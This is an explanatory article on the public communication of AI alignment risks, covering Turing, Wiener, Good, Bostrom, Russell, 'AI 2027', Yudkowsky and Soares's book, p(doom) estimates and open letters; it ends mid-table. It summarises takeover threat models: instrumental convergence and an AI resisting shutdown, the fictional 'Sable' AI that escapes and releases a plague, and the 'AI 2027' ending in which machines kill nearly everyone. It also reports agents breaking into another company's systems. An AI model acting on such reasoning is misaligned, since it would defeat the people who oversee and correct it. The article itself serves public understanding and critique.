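# Public communication of AI alignment concerns by scientists and the media

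## What is being communicated, by whom and to whom

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue the goals that its makers and users intend. A system that pursues other goals is called misaligned. Since the early 1950s, a small number of mathematicians and computer scientists, later joined by physicists and philosophers, have told the public that misalignment could become dangerous once machines are capable enough, because people might no longer be able to correct or stop them. They have used radio talks, journal articles, newspaper columns, books and open letters, the best known of which appeared in 2015 and 2023. Most people see only a sentence or two of the argument, paraphrased under a headline beside a name they may or may not trust.

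### The argument in outline

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They repeatedly score what it does on some measure and adjust it until the scores are high. The measure stands in for what people want, and it rarely matches exactly. Suppose a company trains an assistant on the ratings that users give its answers. The company wants correct answers, but users can rate only what they are able to judge, and they may rate a confident, flattering mistake above an honest "I don't know". Training would then make such mistakes more likely.

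In a weak system this gap does little damage, since the system finds few ways to exploit it and people notice most of them. The worry is that a far more capable system could find high-scoring actions that nobody foresaw and carry them out faster than anyone could check. Training also selects for behaviour that scores well without determining what goal, if any, produces it. A system might do well on every test for reasons that stop applying once people rely on it.

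The last step, that such a system may resist correction, sounds the most like a film. The reasoning behind it is called instrumental convergence, a term that many AI researchers have never met. It holds that very different final goals favour the same intermediate steps. Suppose a system that is meant to cut a firm's electricity bill has a nine in ten chance of hitting its target if it keeps running, and no chance if somebody switches it off. Judged only by that target, staying on is worth nearly as much as success. The same would be true if its goal were to cure a disease. Extra money or computing power would also raise the odds for almost any goal. The system doesn't need to feel fear or hatred, or be conscious, for this to apply. Omohundro (2008) argued that if designers lock away a system's hardware to stop it modifying itself, then for an intelligent system "impediments like these just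 become problems to solve".

The argument that an AI system would resist being switched off holds only if the system has a goal that extends beyond its current task and can influence whether it is switched off. An ordinary chess program meets neither condition. It plays to win, but it does nothing to prevent a power cut. The central question is whether training tends to produce systems that meet both conditions, and people who accept every earlier step of the argument can disagree about it.

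### One headline, several dangers

"AI could destroy humanity" is a fair summary of that argument, but also of several others. A reader may take it to mean misuse, such as a terrorist getting a chatbot to help design a pathogen, in which case the chatbot does exactly what its user intends. Or the reader may think of an accident, in which faulty software reports incoming missiles where there are none and officers fire back. Others will interpret "destroy" loosely and think of harms AI already causes, such as a hiring program marking down women's applications.

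These dangers call for different remedies. Restricting access helps against the terrorist but not against a system that its own developer cannot control. Making AI more obedient, which is alignment in the narrowest sense, would make the terrorist's work easier. A missile-warning system needs testing and backups, and a hiring program needs auditors and a court that will hear complaints. When a headline doesn't specify the danger, readers can't tell from it who should act.

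Alignment concerns sometimes overlap with other concerns about AI. A hiring program trained to pick people who resemble past hires can be described as a small alignment failure, since its makers wanted good employees. But nobody expects it to resist being switched off. Alignment warnings differ from most complaints about software because they involve loss of control, the state in which people can no longer correct or stop a system.

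### Frames, salience and survey experiments

A frame is the choice of what a message stresses and what it leaves out, which suggests what the problem is and who should act. Equivalence framing changes the wording but keeps the facts, as when the same estimate is given as "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" or "a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe." Emphasis framing changes which facts the audience gets. For example, one article on a new system may focus on its use in medicine and another on a safety test it failed, and both can be accurate. Most disputes over AI warnings are about emphasis. If people respond differently to two equivalent sentences, the wording alone caused the difference, whereas different responses to two sets of facts may simply reflect what people learned from them.

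Researchers use survey experiments to test whether a frame has any effect. They give randomly chosen groups of respondents different messages and compare the answers. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, ran several such experiments in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. One asked whether people should manage the technology carefully, and called it "AI" for some respondents, "robots" for others and "AI and robots" for the rest. Average agreement differed by less than a tenth of a point, no more than chance would produce. A second experiment varied what was emphasised before respondents answered questions about military AI and about cooperation with China. One group received a nationalist message, another a message on the risks of an arms race, a third an appeal to common humanity, and a fourth no message. The researchers also checked that "don't know" answers ran at about 12 to 14 percent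 in every group, because the groups would not have been comparable if one message had led more people to skip the question.

Salience is how high people rank an issue relative to others, which can differ from how much it worries them when they are asked about it. In the same survey, GovAI had respondents rate the importance of thirteen AI governance problems, including value alignment, hiring bias, cyber attacks and the failure of critical AI systems. Value alignment averaged 2.55, where 3 meant "very important", but all thirteen averages fell between 2.47 and 2.62, so the high score doesn't show that respondents were especially concerned about alignment. When the researchers included "harmful consequences of AI" among fifteen global risks, it tied for the lowest perceived likelihood, at 45 percent, and came second from the bottom on expected impact. Both comparisons were limited to lists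 that the researchers drew up. A stricter test of salience asks people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list.

A warning starts as a claim that somebody puts into words. A messenger delivers the words, an outlet selects from them and adds a headline, and an audience interprets the result according to its own idea of what "AI" is. Much can change along the way, and the early history has examples at nearly every step.

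### From Turing to the newspapers, 1951–2022

The fear of machines ruling people is older than computers. Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* made it famous, but he had already written about it in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, which Pessimists Archive reprints in *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*. In the letter, Butler asked readers what sort of creature would succeed man and urged them to destroy every machine. The scientists who took up the subject in the twentieth century knew Butler's work, and some cited him.

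In a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, Alan Turing, the mathematician who had laid much of the groundwork of computer science, said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by cutting the power at the right moments, he said, they should feel humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". In another talk, from about 1951, he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Historians still disagree about how seriously he meant it.

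Few people heard Turing's talk. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the usual audience of the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow service, at around 90,000 for a single broadcast, about one percent of radio listeners. Ten days earlier, in the same series, the physicist Douglas Hartree had assured the same listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing accepted that the machine does only what people order, but he denied that people who give an order must know its consequences. Not knowing those consequences is a good part of the alignment problem. The only review that Jones could find, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*, did not mention any danger. Armstrong wrote that he disliked the idea of a thinking machine because it rested on a misuse of words, not because it frightened him.

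In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that people may not be able to stop a machine in time if it pursues the wrong goal. He rejected the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in. He pointed out that checkers programs of the day could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He then imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, because it could not practise on real wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules in a way that destroys the country. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner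 with bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped it. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally, and advised anyone who starts a machine they cannot stop in time to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

This is a warning about misalignment and loss of control, but unlike later versions, it does not depend on the machine resisting. People lose control because they act more slowly than the machine and lack the information that would tell them to intervene, so even if they have an off switch, they do not know when to use it. The audience had also changed. Wiener adapted the article from a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and published it in *Science*, so he was now addressing his correction of the man in the street to scientists.

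Later writers most often quote a passage by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a 1959 report, which Stafforini quotes in *Irving John Good*, he had already written that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings.

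Good nevertheless favored building an ultraintelligent machine, and his paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on its early construction. An article in Gizmodo observes that people who quote him almost always drop both that opening sentence and the proviso about docility. Even the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on alignment, ends its quotation just before the proviso. Leaving out the opening sentence makes Good sound as if he wanted people to hold back, while leaving out the proviso makes the famous passage read almost like an advertisement.

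For half a century after Wiener, the subject was discussed mostly by specialists and novelists. That changed in 2014 with a newspaper article and a book. The article, *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), appeared in the British *Independent* on 1 May. It was signed by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. They used the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* to introduce the subject, and wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history". They said that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned how to avoid the risks.

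Editors at The Independent wrote the odd headline, which opened with Stephen Hawking, a cosmologist and the most famous of the four authors, and left out the only one who worked on AI. Two days later, UPI's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), a news agency report, credited the other three as co-writers but presented Hawking as the speaker. It said that dismissing the *threat* of AI would be the worst mistake in history, omitting the original "potentially" and replacing "notion of highly intelligent machines" with "threat". By 5 May, the headline of a blog post, Strategic Study India's *Stephen Hawking Warns Of Possible Dire Threat To Mankind* (2014), had Hawking calling the creation of AI, rather than its dismissal, perhaps humanity's worst mistake. One blog doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a few steps are enough to change the meaning this much.

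Other outlets took a different point from the same text. A notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) described it as a call for more research, and mentioned that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all advised the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. This matches the ending, where the four complain that hardly anyone is studying the problem outside a few small non-profit institutes, including the Cambridge centre. In April, the blogger Wei quoted that ending in *We should take Skynet seriously*, though nothing in the quoted passage resembles Skynet, the computer that makes war on people in the *Terminator* films.

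Two months after the *Independent* article, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which developed the argument at book length. Bostrom held that a system could combine great intelligence with almost any final goal, and that instrumental convergence would make most of those goals dangerous. His best-known example is a system set to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns the Earth and more into paperclips. The example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, except that the machine is capable enough to stop its owner from closing the plant.

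In 2015 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the typical dismissal when he compared worrying about evil, human-killing AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison allows that the problem could arise one day, but he objected to spending effort on it now. Those who gave the warnings replied that research on the problem might take longer than building the machines. Wiener had made this point in 1960, when he argued that understanding of machines has to advance in step with their performance. That reply takes longer to explain than Ng's comparison, which fits in a headline. The comparison also changed the subject somewhat, since evil robots come from films and neither Wiener nor Bostrom had supposed that the machine would be evil.

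University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* records that Hawking, at the launch of a Cambridge research centre in 2016, repeated his line that creating AI could be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. His 2014 article had said "would be" the biggest. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories that dominate public discussion of AI. The scholars described the negative stories as either "existentially spectacular", with a superintelligence taking over, or "individually threatening", with AI endangering a person's job or safety. They blamed the media, science fiction and the big technology companies for the polarisation of AI stories. Chubb and colleagues note that they collected opinions about the stories and did not count the stories themselves.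 If the scholars were right, the public had few chances to hear the simplest version of the concern, Wiener's example of a factory that follows its owner's instructions and ruins him.

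## Analogies, scenarios and stated probabilities

Most people who warn about misaligned AI never get to present the whole argument, so they use a familiar story or an image short enough for an interview. This usually conveys one step of the argument, and listeners fill in the rest from films, the news or their own experience with computers.

### Wishes, paperclips and gorillas

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long used the stories of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat his dinner, and of the genie who grants wishes literally. Russell (2014) explained in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an outcome depends on many variables and the objective mentions only some of them, a system optimising that objective will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so does not lower its score and may raise it slightly. For example,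 if a firm scores its delivery software only on speed and fuel use, the software may send lorries past bedroom windows at three in the morning, when the roads are empty. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem* gives a household example in which an owner asks a robot for a high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat, so the robot cooks the cat.

The Midas story shows that harm can follow from obedience. But it also suggests that Midas was merely careless, and that more careful wording could have made his wish safer. Modern developers train systems on scores instead of wording a wish, and a current chatbot can explain why people don't want their cat cooked. The story blurs the difference between whether a system can work out what people want and whether training makes it act accordingly.

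In the old tales, unlike in the warning, mistakes can also be undone. Dionysus let Midas wash his gift away in a river, and genies tend to grant three wishes. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, remarks that the third wish is always to undo the first two. People who lost control of a machine would have no such wish, and a listener who knows only the fairy tale will miss this. Russell's proposed remedy is meant to let people keep correcting the machine. As Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes it, the machine would start out uncertain about what people prefer and would look to them for guidance. Russell argues that such a machine has no incentive to stop people from switching it off.

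The paperclip maximiser is older than the 2014 book that made it famous. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. In the same passage he wrote that a superintelligence could equally have service to humanity as its highest goal and no desire to revolt. The encyclopedic entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips suit the example because they carry little apparent danger or emotional load, whereas a machine whose goal was to win wars would bring its own associations. The example can therefore illustrate how a machine might cause harm without malice.

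The paperclip example doesn't explain how a system would come to have such a goal. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing it, an explanation that fits hand-written goals better than trained ones. Paperclips make a clean example because they are dull, but their dullness also makes the example easy to laugh at. An article reproduced in Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* concedes that the idea "does not sound terribly frightening" and explains that the apparently silly scenario has a serious point. People who take the scenario as a forecast reasonably ask who would build such a thing. Few retellings mention that Bostrom's paper ends by recommending that superintelligence be developed "with great care, as soon as possible", on the grounds that it could help against other dangers.

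Russell's other favourite comparison is with gorillas. As You On AI's *Stuart Russell* summarises it, the ancestors of gorillas and humans split about ten million years ago, the human branch became more intelligent, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans choose to do. The comparison conveys that power follows intelligence. Because humans don't hate gorillas, it also conveys that the weaker party can lose out without anybody meaning it harm.

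However, the gorilla comparison leaves out goals. Gorillas did not design, train or test humans, and alignment researchers are betting that doing so with AI makes a difference. The comparison also ranks gorillas, humans and machines on a single scale of intelligence, which Russell himself rejects. He points out that a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, while a chess program plans well but cannot remember, and he does not expect a single moment when AI "exceeds human intelligence". Kraus (2025) also argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that intelligence is not the same as power. A machine that set out to take over would need a copy of itself outside its developer's control and probably access to laboratories, and people can guard against both.

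### Nuclear war, pandemics and "grown, not crafted"

Comparisons with nuclear war and pandemics convey how large the danger is and that governments should deal with it. They don't explain how AI would cause the harm, and the listener's first guess is likely to be wrong. Nuclear war suggests misuse or accident, because a missile flies when somebody launches it or a warning system fails. A virus copies itself without permission, but it can't plan, as a misaligned AI might. Both comparisons also make the AI warning seem better supported than it is, since Hiroshima and the 1918 influenza happened and nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

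Both sides can use the nuclear comparison. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) admit that some comparisons make alignment look easier. They then list ways in which superintelligence would be worse than nuclear weapons, which do not copy or improve themselves and are not smarter than humanity. Kraus replies that this is just another analogy and offers his own. Nuclear weapons descended from explosives that were already lethal, he argues, while AI so far descends mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. The book's comparison with nuclear reactors is more useful because it explains something about the danger besides its size. A chain reaction can accelerate faster than its operators can respond, and the margin between a working reactor and a runaway one is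 narrow.

The phrase "grown, not crafted" also comes from Yudkowsky and Soares. It refers to training, which adjusts billions of numbers over months using trillions of words. The final numbers determine what the system does, but reading them does not reveal its behaviour as reading ordinary program code would. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to parents knowing how to make a baby without knowing how its DNA will shape its conduct. *Resources for Chapter 2* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that AI is not "just another machine".

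Describing AI as grown is a good correction to the idea that programmers typed in every response, but it misleads when it implies that developers can only wait and see what comes up. They choose the training data, pause, run tests and train again, and interpretability researchers have begun to read parts of the result. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, argues that growing AI may even count against the book's conclusion, because systems trained on human writing take in human values and ways of thinking. One of the book's examples of an alien mind is "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, but Collier finds its jealousy all too human. She adds that by September 2025 developers had made such open hostility very rare in chatbots. She also notes that Yudkowsky predicted alien values in 2006, when he still expected people to craft AI by hand. If the danger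 lies in superintelligence itself, as he argued then, the way today's systems are made can't be the main evidence for it.

### "AI 2027" and the dated scenario

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario that, unlike an analogy, has a timetable. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, almost month by month as its AI systems take over more and more of the work of building their successors. The story has two endings. In one, the AI race continues and the machines eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and a small group of people keeps control.

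Unlike the paperclip example, a scenario shows readers who makes each decision, what they know at the time and where they might have acted differently. Readers can also point to the step they find implausible, which is hard to do with a fairy tale. But every added detail makes a story less likely, even as it makes it more vivid. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 35 percent.

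The date causes a separate problem because it becomes the headline. When the authors wrote, 2027 was roughly the single year they thought most likely for the decisive advance, but their median estimates were later, a distinction the title can't convey. If 2028 begins without that advance, many readers will take the warning as refuted, although the argument about misalignment doesn't depend on the year.

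Much of the criticism of "AI 2027" also concerned its dates. In June 2025 the blogger titotal attacked the forecasting model behind them, arguing that its curve shot upwards from almost any starting point. Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. Collier, who focuses on the plot, calls "AI 2027" a relatively extreme view, but observes that even its proponents expect several competing systems to become more capable and more power-seeking over a period of years, which would give people plenty of chances to catch them. Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful about such chances, although their work and "AI 2027" sound like the same warning to a newspaper reader.

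### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The book came out in September 2025 and reached the bestseller lists. Its title is a conditional with no date or probability, so the passing of time can't disprove it, and the "if" implies that people can still stop anyone from building the thing. The full thesis, which Kraus quotes, is narrower than the title. It covers only a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like present understanding, so the authors leave open that people might one day build one safely. They also don't put the chance of survival at zero. The blogger thezvi, in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, reports an estimate of roughly 0.5 to 2 percent.

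Hedging can also make a message less appealing. The critical review *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"* jokes about a rebuttal called "If Anyone Builds It, Low Odds Anyone Dies", followed by a clause about serious challenges and global cooperation, and says editors would probably like it less. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes two camps that each say what they believe and also think their own tone is better publicity. Those who favour gradual measures think moderation preserves opportunities in universities, industry and government. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, market-tested language and might respond to someone who speaks plainly.

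Some people recommended the book without adopting its conclusion. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, praised it for exploring "possibilities" that raise critical questions, a much weaker claim than the one in the title. Transformer's *Book Review* describes hoping for a wake-up call and finding the book a chore to read. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets aside the style and the personalities, on the grounds that all that matters about such a claim is whether it is correct.

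Kraus concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not prove its thesis. One of the book's main arguments is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction but produced creatures that crave ice cream, so training an AI to be helpful may likewise produce something that craves things nobody intended. Kraus answers that evolution had no engineer to pause it, run tests and make changes. He also thinks that people could use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the alignment problem on its own would already be too dangerous to trust.

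The book also contains a scenario in which an AI called Sable escapes, starts a plague and takes over. Kraus finds the humans in it implausibly inattentive. Sable can solve the most famous open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. The book's supplement answers that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". That may be true of some shocks, but it is weak support for a story in which every defence fails.

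Collier's main complaint is that the book gives only two sentences to the idea that AI will leap suddenly from below human level to far above it. The authors argue that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, which she thinks makes sense if such a leap happens. If progress is continuous, even if fast, people can learn from one system before they build the next. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments do not depend on a sudden leap, but she was not persuaded.

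The philosopher William MacAskill and MIRI's Rob Bensinger had a similar disagreement in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics had accused MIRI of treating today's safety research as irrelevant to a superintelligence. MIRI's response was that it considers the research insufficient. MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so sure the research would be insufficient, even if AI systems help with it and other measures provide extra time.

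In the same exchange, MacAskill described trying to persuade a wealthy donor to fund AI safety. He failed because the donor took "AI safety" to mean "stop AI development" and thought the idea dumb. MacAskill suspected that an earlier article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was to blame. Bensinger complained that readers of MacAskill's critical review would never guess how much the two sides agreed on. MacAskill rates the risk of an AI takeover as high, favours slowing the most dangerous phase of development and does not object to governments monitoring large computers. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, answered that the book deliberately puts its strongest claim at the centre and that reviewers were right to respond to it. This seems fair, because a title that asserts near-certainty leads people to argue about near-certainty, even when they would back many of the same precautions.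 One donor's reaction, however, does not show how the book affected the public.

### Science fiction and the word "wants"

Many readers of these works have already seen *The Terminator*. The scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed in 2020 named it more often than any other example of the fiction that shapes public views of AI, followed by HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They complained that such stories give AI a humanoid body and an evil character and hide the people who design and operate it. One said that the future would be "more like Google than like The Terminator". Another suggested replacing "AI" with "software" in any such story and checking whether the story still makes sense. The study is now dated. Almost all of the interviewees considered superintelligence a matter for fiction, but they were interviewed more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

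Their complaint about the imagery doesn't depend on that forecast, and people who fear superintelligence have reason to share it. The Terminator conveys loss of control instantly, but with the wrong motive. An audience that expects dangerous AI to be hateful will relax when a polite assistant shows no hatred. HAL, from 2001: A Space Odyssey, is a better guide. One interviewee said the film shows a system that ranked the mission above the crew's lives, "an error of specification from a software standpoint", which is close to the problem with Wiener's factory.

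The dispute over verbs is harder to settle. Zach Seward, an editor at *The New York Times* whom Willison (2024) quotes, called AI the most anthropomorphised technology in history, starting with the word "intelligence". He thought anthropomorphic language misleads people and suggests that they are subservient to the machine and can do nothing about it. A warning meant to prompt action should avoid giving that impression.

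Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "want" constantly. According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, reliably steering towards certain outcomes and adapting when obstacles appear. The definition makes no claim about feelings. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *The Road to Wanting* allows that a thermostat's behaviour is a little like wanting, but points out that a thermostat doesn't predict consequences or search for actions that would lead to a preferred outcome.

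Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, defends such verbs on practical grounds. In One Useful Thing's *On the necessity of a sin*, he admits that experts have good reasons to be nervous about them, but finds that AI is easiest to work with if one thinks of it as "an alien person" (quoted in Willison, 2025). His advice is for users, who find out quickly when the metaphor fails, whereas readers of a warning about future systems cannot test it this way.

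Instead of saying that a system "wants" something, a writer could say that it "selects actions that make a certain outcome more likely, and selects different ones when something blocks the first". That is accurate but far too long for a headline, so defenders of "wants" have a point. But the longer wording raises the question of how wide a range of obstacles the system can deal with, which "wants" obscures. The book's own example is Stockfish, a chess program that defends its pieces and lays traps. On the board, it behaves just as if it wanted to win, but like any ordinary chess program it would do nothing about a power cut. The argument about superintelligence depends on a system that would act to prevent one, and "wants" is used for both kinds of system. A writer can keep the word and say which obstacles the system has been seen to get around.

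### What a p(doom) figure means

Many interviewers prefer a number to a metaphor. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency, so the figure expresses a degree of belief, based on the person's judgement of several uncertain steps. It helps to consider those steps separately.

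In an invented example, Anna estimates the risk of extinction from superintelligence by 2050. She gives a probability of 0.5 that somebody builds superintelligence by then, 0.4 that people lose control of it if it is built, and 0.5 that humanity goes extinct if they lose control. Her probability that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10 percent. The numbers can be multiplied because each one after the first is conditional on the previous step having happened.

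Ben thinks superintelligence is probably a long way off and gives it a one in eight chance of arriving by 2050. If it does arrive, he puts the probability of losing control of it at 0.8, and he thinks extinction would then be certain. His estimate is therefore 0.125 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.10, or 10 percent, the same as Anna's, and on a panel the two would appear to agree. But if a company announced that it had built superintelligence and everyone believed it, Anna's estimate would double to 20 percent, while Ben's would rise to 80 percent.

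| What the interviewer asks about (up to 2050) | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction, if somebody builds superintelligence | 20% | 80% |
| Loss of control | 20% | 10% |
| Loss of control, if somebody builds superintelligence | 40% | 80% |

Anna's honest answers range from 10 to 40 percent, even though her beliefs stay the same. Her answer also depends on the period. If the interviewer asked about 2100, she might raise her first factor to 0.9, and her figure for extinction would become 18 percent.

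The outcome is the part people most often leave vague. Bostrom (2009) counts as an existential disaster anything that kills off intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Under such a definition, a lasting loss of control may qualify even if everyone lives. Anna would then report a p(doom) of 20 percent while Ben stayed at 10, so Anna, who had seemed as worried as Ben, would now seem twice as worried.

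Older estimates of human survival have the same problem. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 30 percent chance of failing to survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who put the odds of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than even. Both figures cover all causes, not just AI. Spread evenly, Leslie's risk is about 7 percent per century, compared with at least 50 percent for Rees, so the two estimates are much further apart than they first appear. Rees had also written about the survival of "our present civilisation" rather than of humanity, and civilisation could collapse with billions of people still alive.

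Leaving out the "if" can change a claim just as much. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI. The book's title leaves open whether anybody will build a superintelligence, but the figure for Roose includes the chance that somebody builds one in his lifetime, so it is the stronger claim. MacAskill, who has given a range of 1 to 10 percent, at least added that the figure depends on what exactly one means.

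Splitting a probability into factors introduces its own bias. Someone who divides the road to extinction into ten steps and gives each an 80 percent chance ends up at about 11 percent, despite judging every step likely. Yudkowsky has warned against this for years. The same method can also raise the estimate of risk if it is applied to the steps needed for a good outcome. Bensinger used it this way against MacAskill, arguing that a race to superintelligence ends well only if many things go right, and that it is hard to be more than 90 percent confident in all of them together. However, catastrophe also depends on several steps, and the failure of one may be enough to prevent it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call such a failure a "survival story". In one of their stories, AI becomes extremely powerful and humanity survives because people have managed to align it. Anna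 gives that step a better than even chance, so she thinks this story is more likely than not, but readers can't tell that from her 10 percent.

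## Open letters and joint statements

Two people who disagree about every step of the argument for AI risk could hardly write an article about it together, but both could sign a sentence saying that the risk deserves attention. Organisers of joint statements therefore look for wording that people can accept for different reasons. They also recruit signatories whom reporters will recognise, and publish when editors are likely to run the story.

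Each claim added to an open letter loses some potential signers. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi places a July 2026 statement on the "Pareto frontier" between explicitness and who will sign, meaning that the organisers could not have made it more explicit without losing important signers. Vague wording helps because people who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and people who put it at 60 percent can all sign a text that mentions "a real risk", whereas a text that called catastrophe likely would lose everyone with a low estimate.

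Because a short joint statement has no room for an argument, readers have to judge it by who signed it. The web page for the best-known example, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, labels each signatory either an AI scientist or an "other notable figure". It lists Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as a scientist, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as a notable figure, along with the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

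Outsiders can often infer how a statement's release was timed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is time-stamped 4:01 UTC, one minute past midnight in New York, which suggests reporters had the text in advance and had agreed to hold it. The July 2026 statement came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*, Altman was also due to meet White House officials that week, and a deadline in a presidential order on AI fell on 1 August. The organisers may not have planned around either date, but the timing gave reporters a reason to contact them.

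### Five statements and their demands

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI. The signatories, among them Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, recommended more research to this end, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". AI researchers could sign without believing AI was dangerous, since they were recommending more of the work they already did. Within days Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research. The institute had just brought many of the signatories together at a conference in Puerto Rico, so it's hard to say how much the letter itself contributed.

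The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was far more demanding. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The letter gives no measure of "more powerful". The signatories also called for watermarks, auditors, liability rules and new regulators, and raised concerns about propaganda, job losses and loss of control. The letter made so many claims that almost any reader could find one to reject. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, whose "Stochastic Parrots" paper the letter cites, publicly criticised it.

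The Future of Life Institute's open letter stated that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general, but the institute still had to repeat this days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The FAQs open with a warning that the answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. The signatories had agreed to the letter's text, but each could interpret it differently. When Yoshua Bengio signed, Mila, the research institute he founded in Quebec, announced it in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The announcement's full title describes the letter as a plea for safer AI systems, which sounds much milder than a moratorium.

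No leading company adopted the pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for. Two months after that call, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that demanded no specific action. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and in July 2026 employees of the AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

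| Statement | Length | Demand | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust and beneficial AI, January 2015 | A few paragraphs, with a separate research agenda | More research on making AI do what people want | Thousands, including Hawking, Russell and Musk | $10 million from Musk for research |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 600 words | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810; anyone could sign | No leading company adopted the pause |
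| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Treat reducing the risk of extinction as a global priority | Hundreds, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies | The president of the European Commission quoted it that September |
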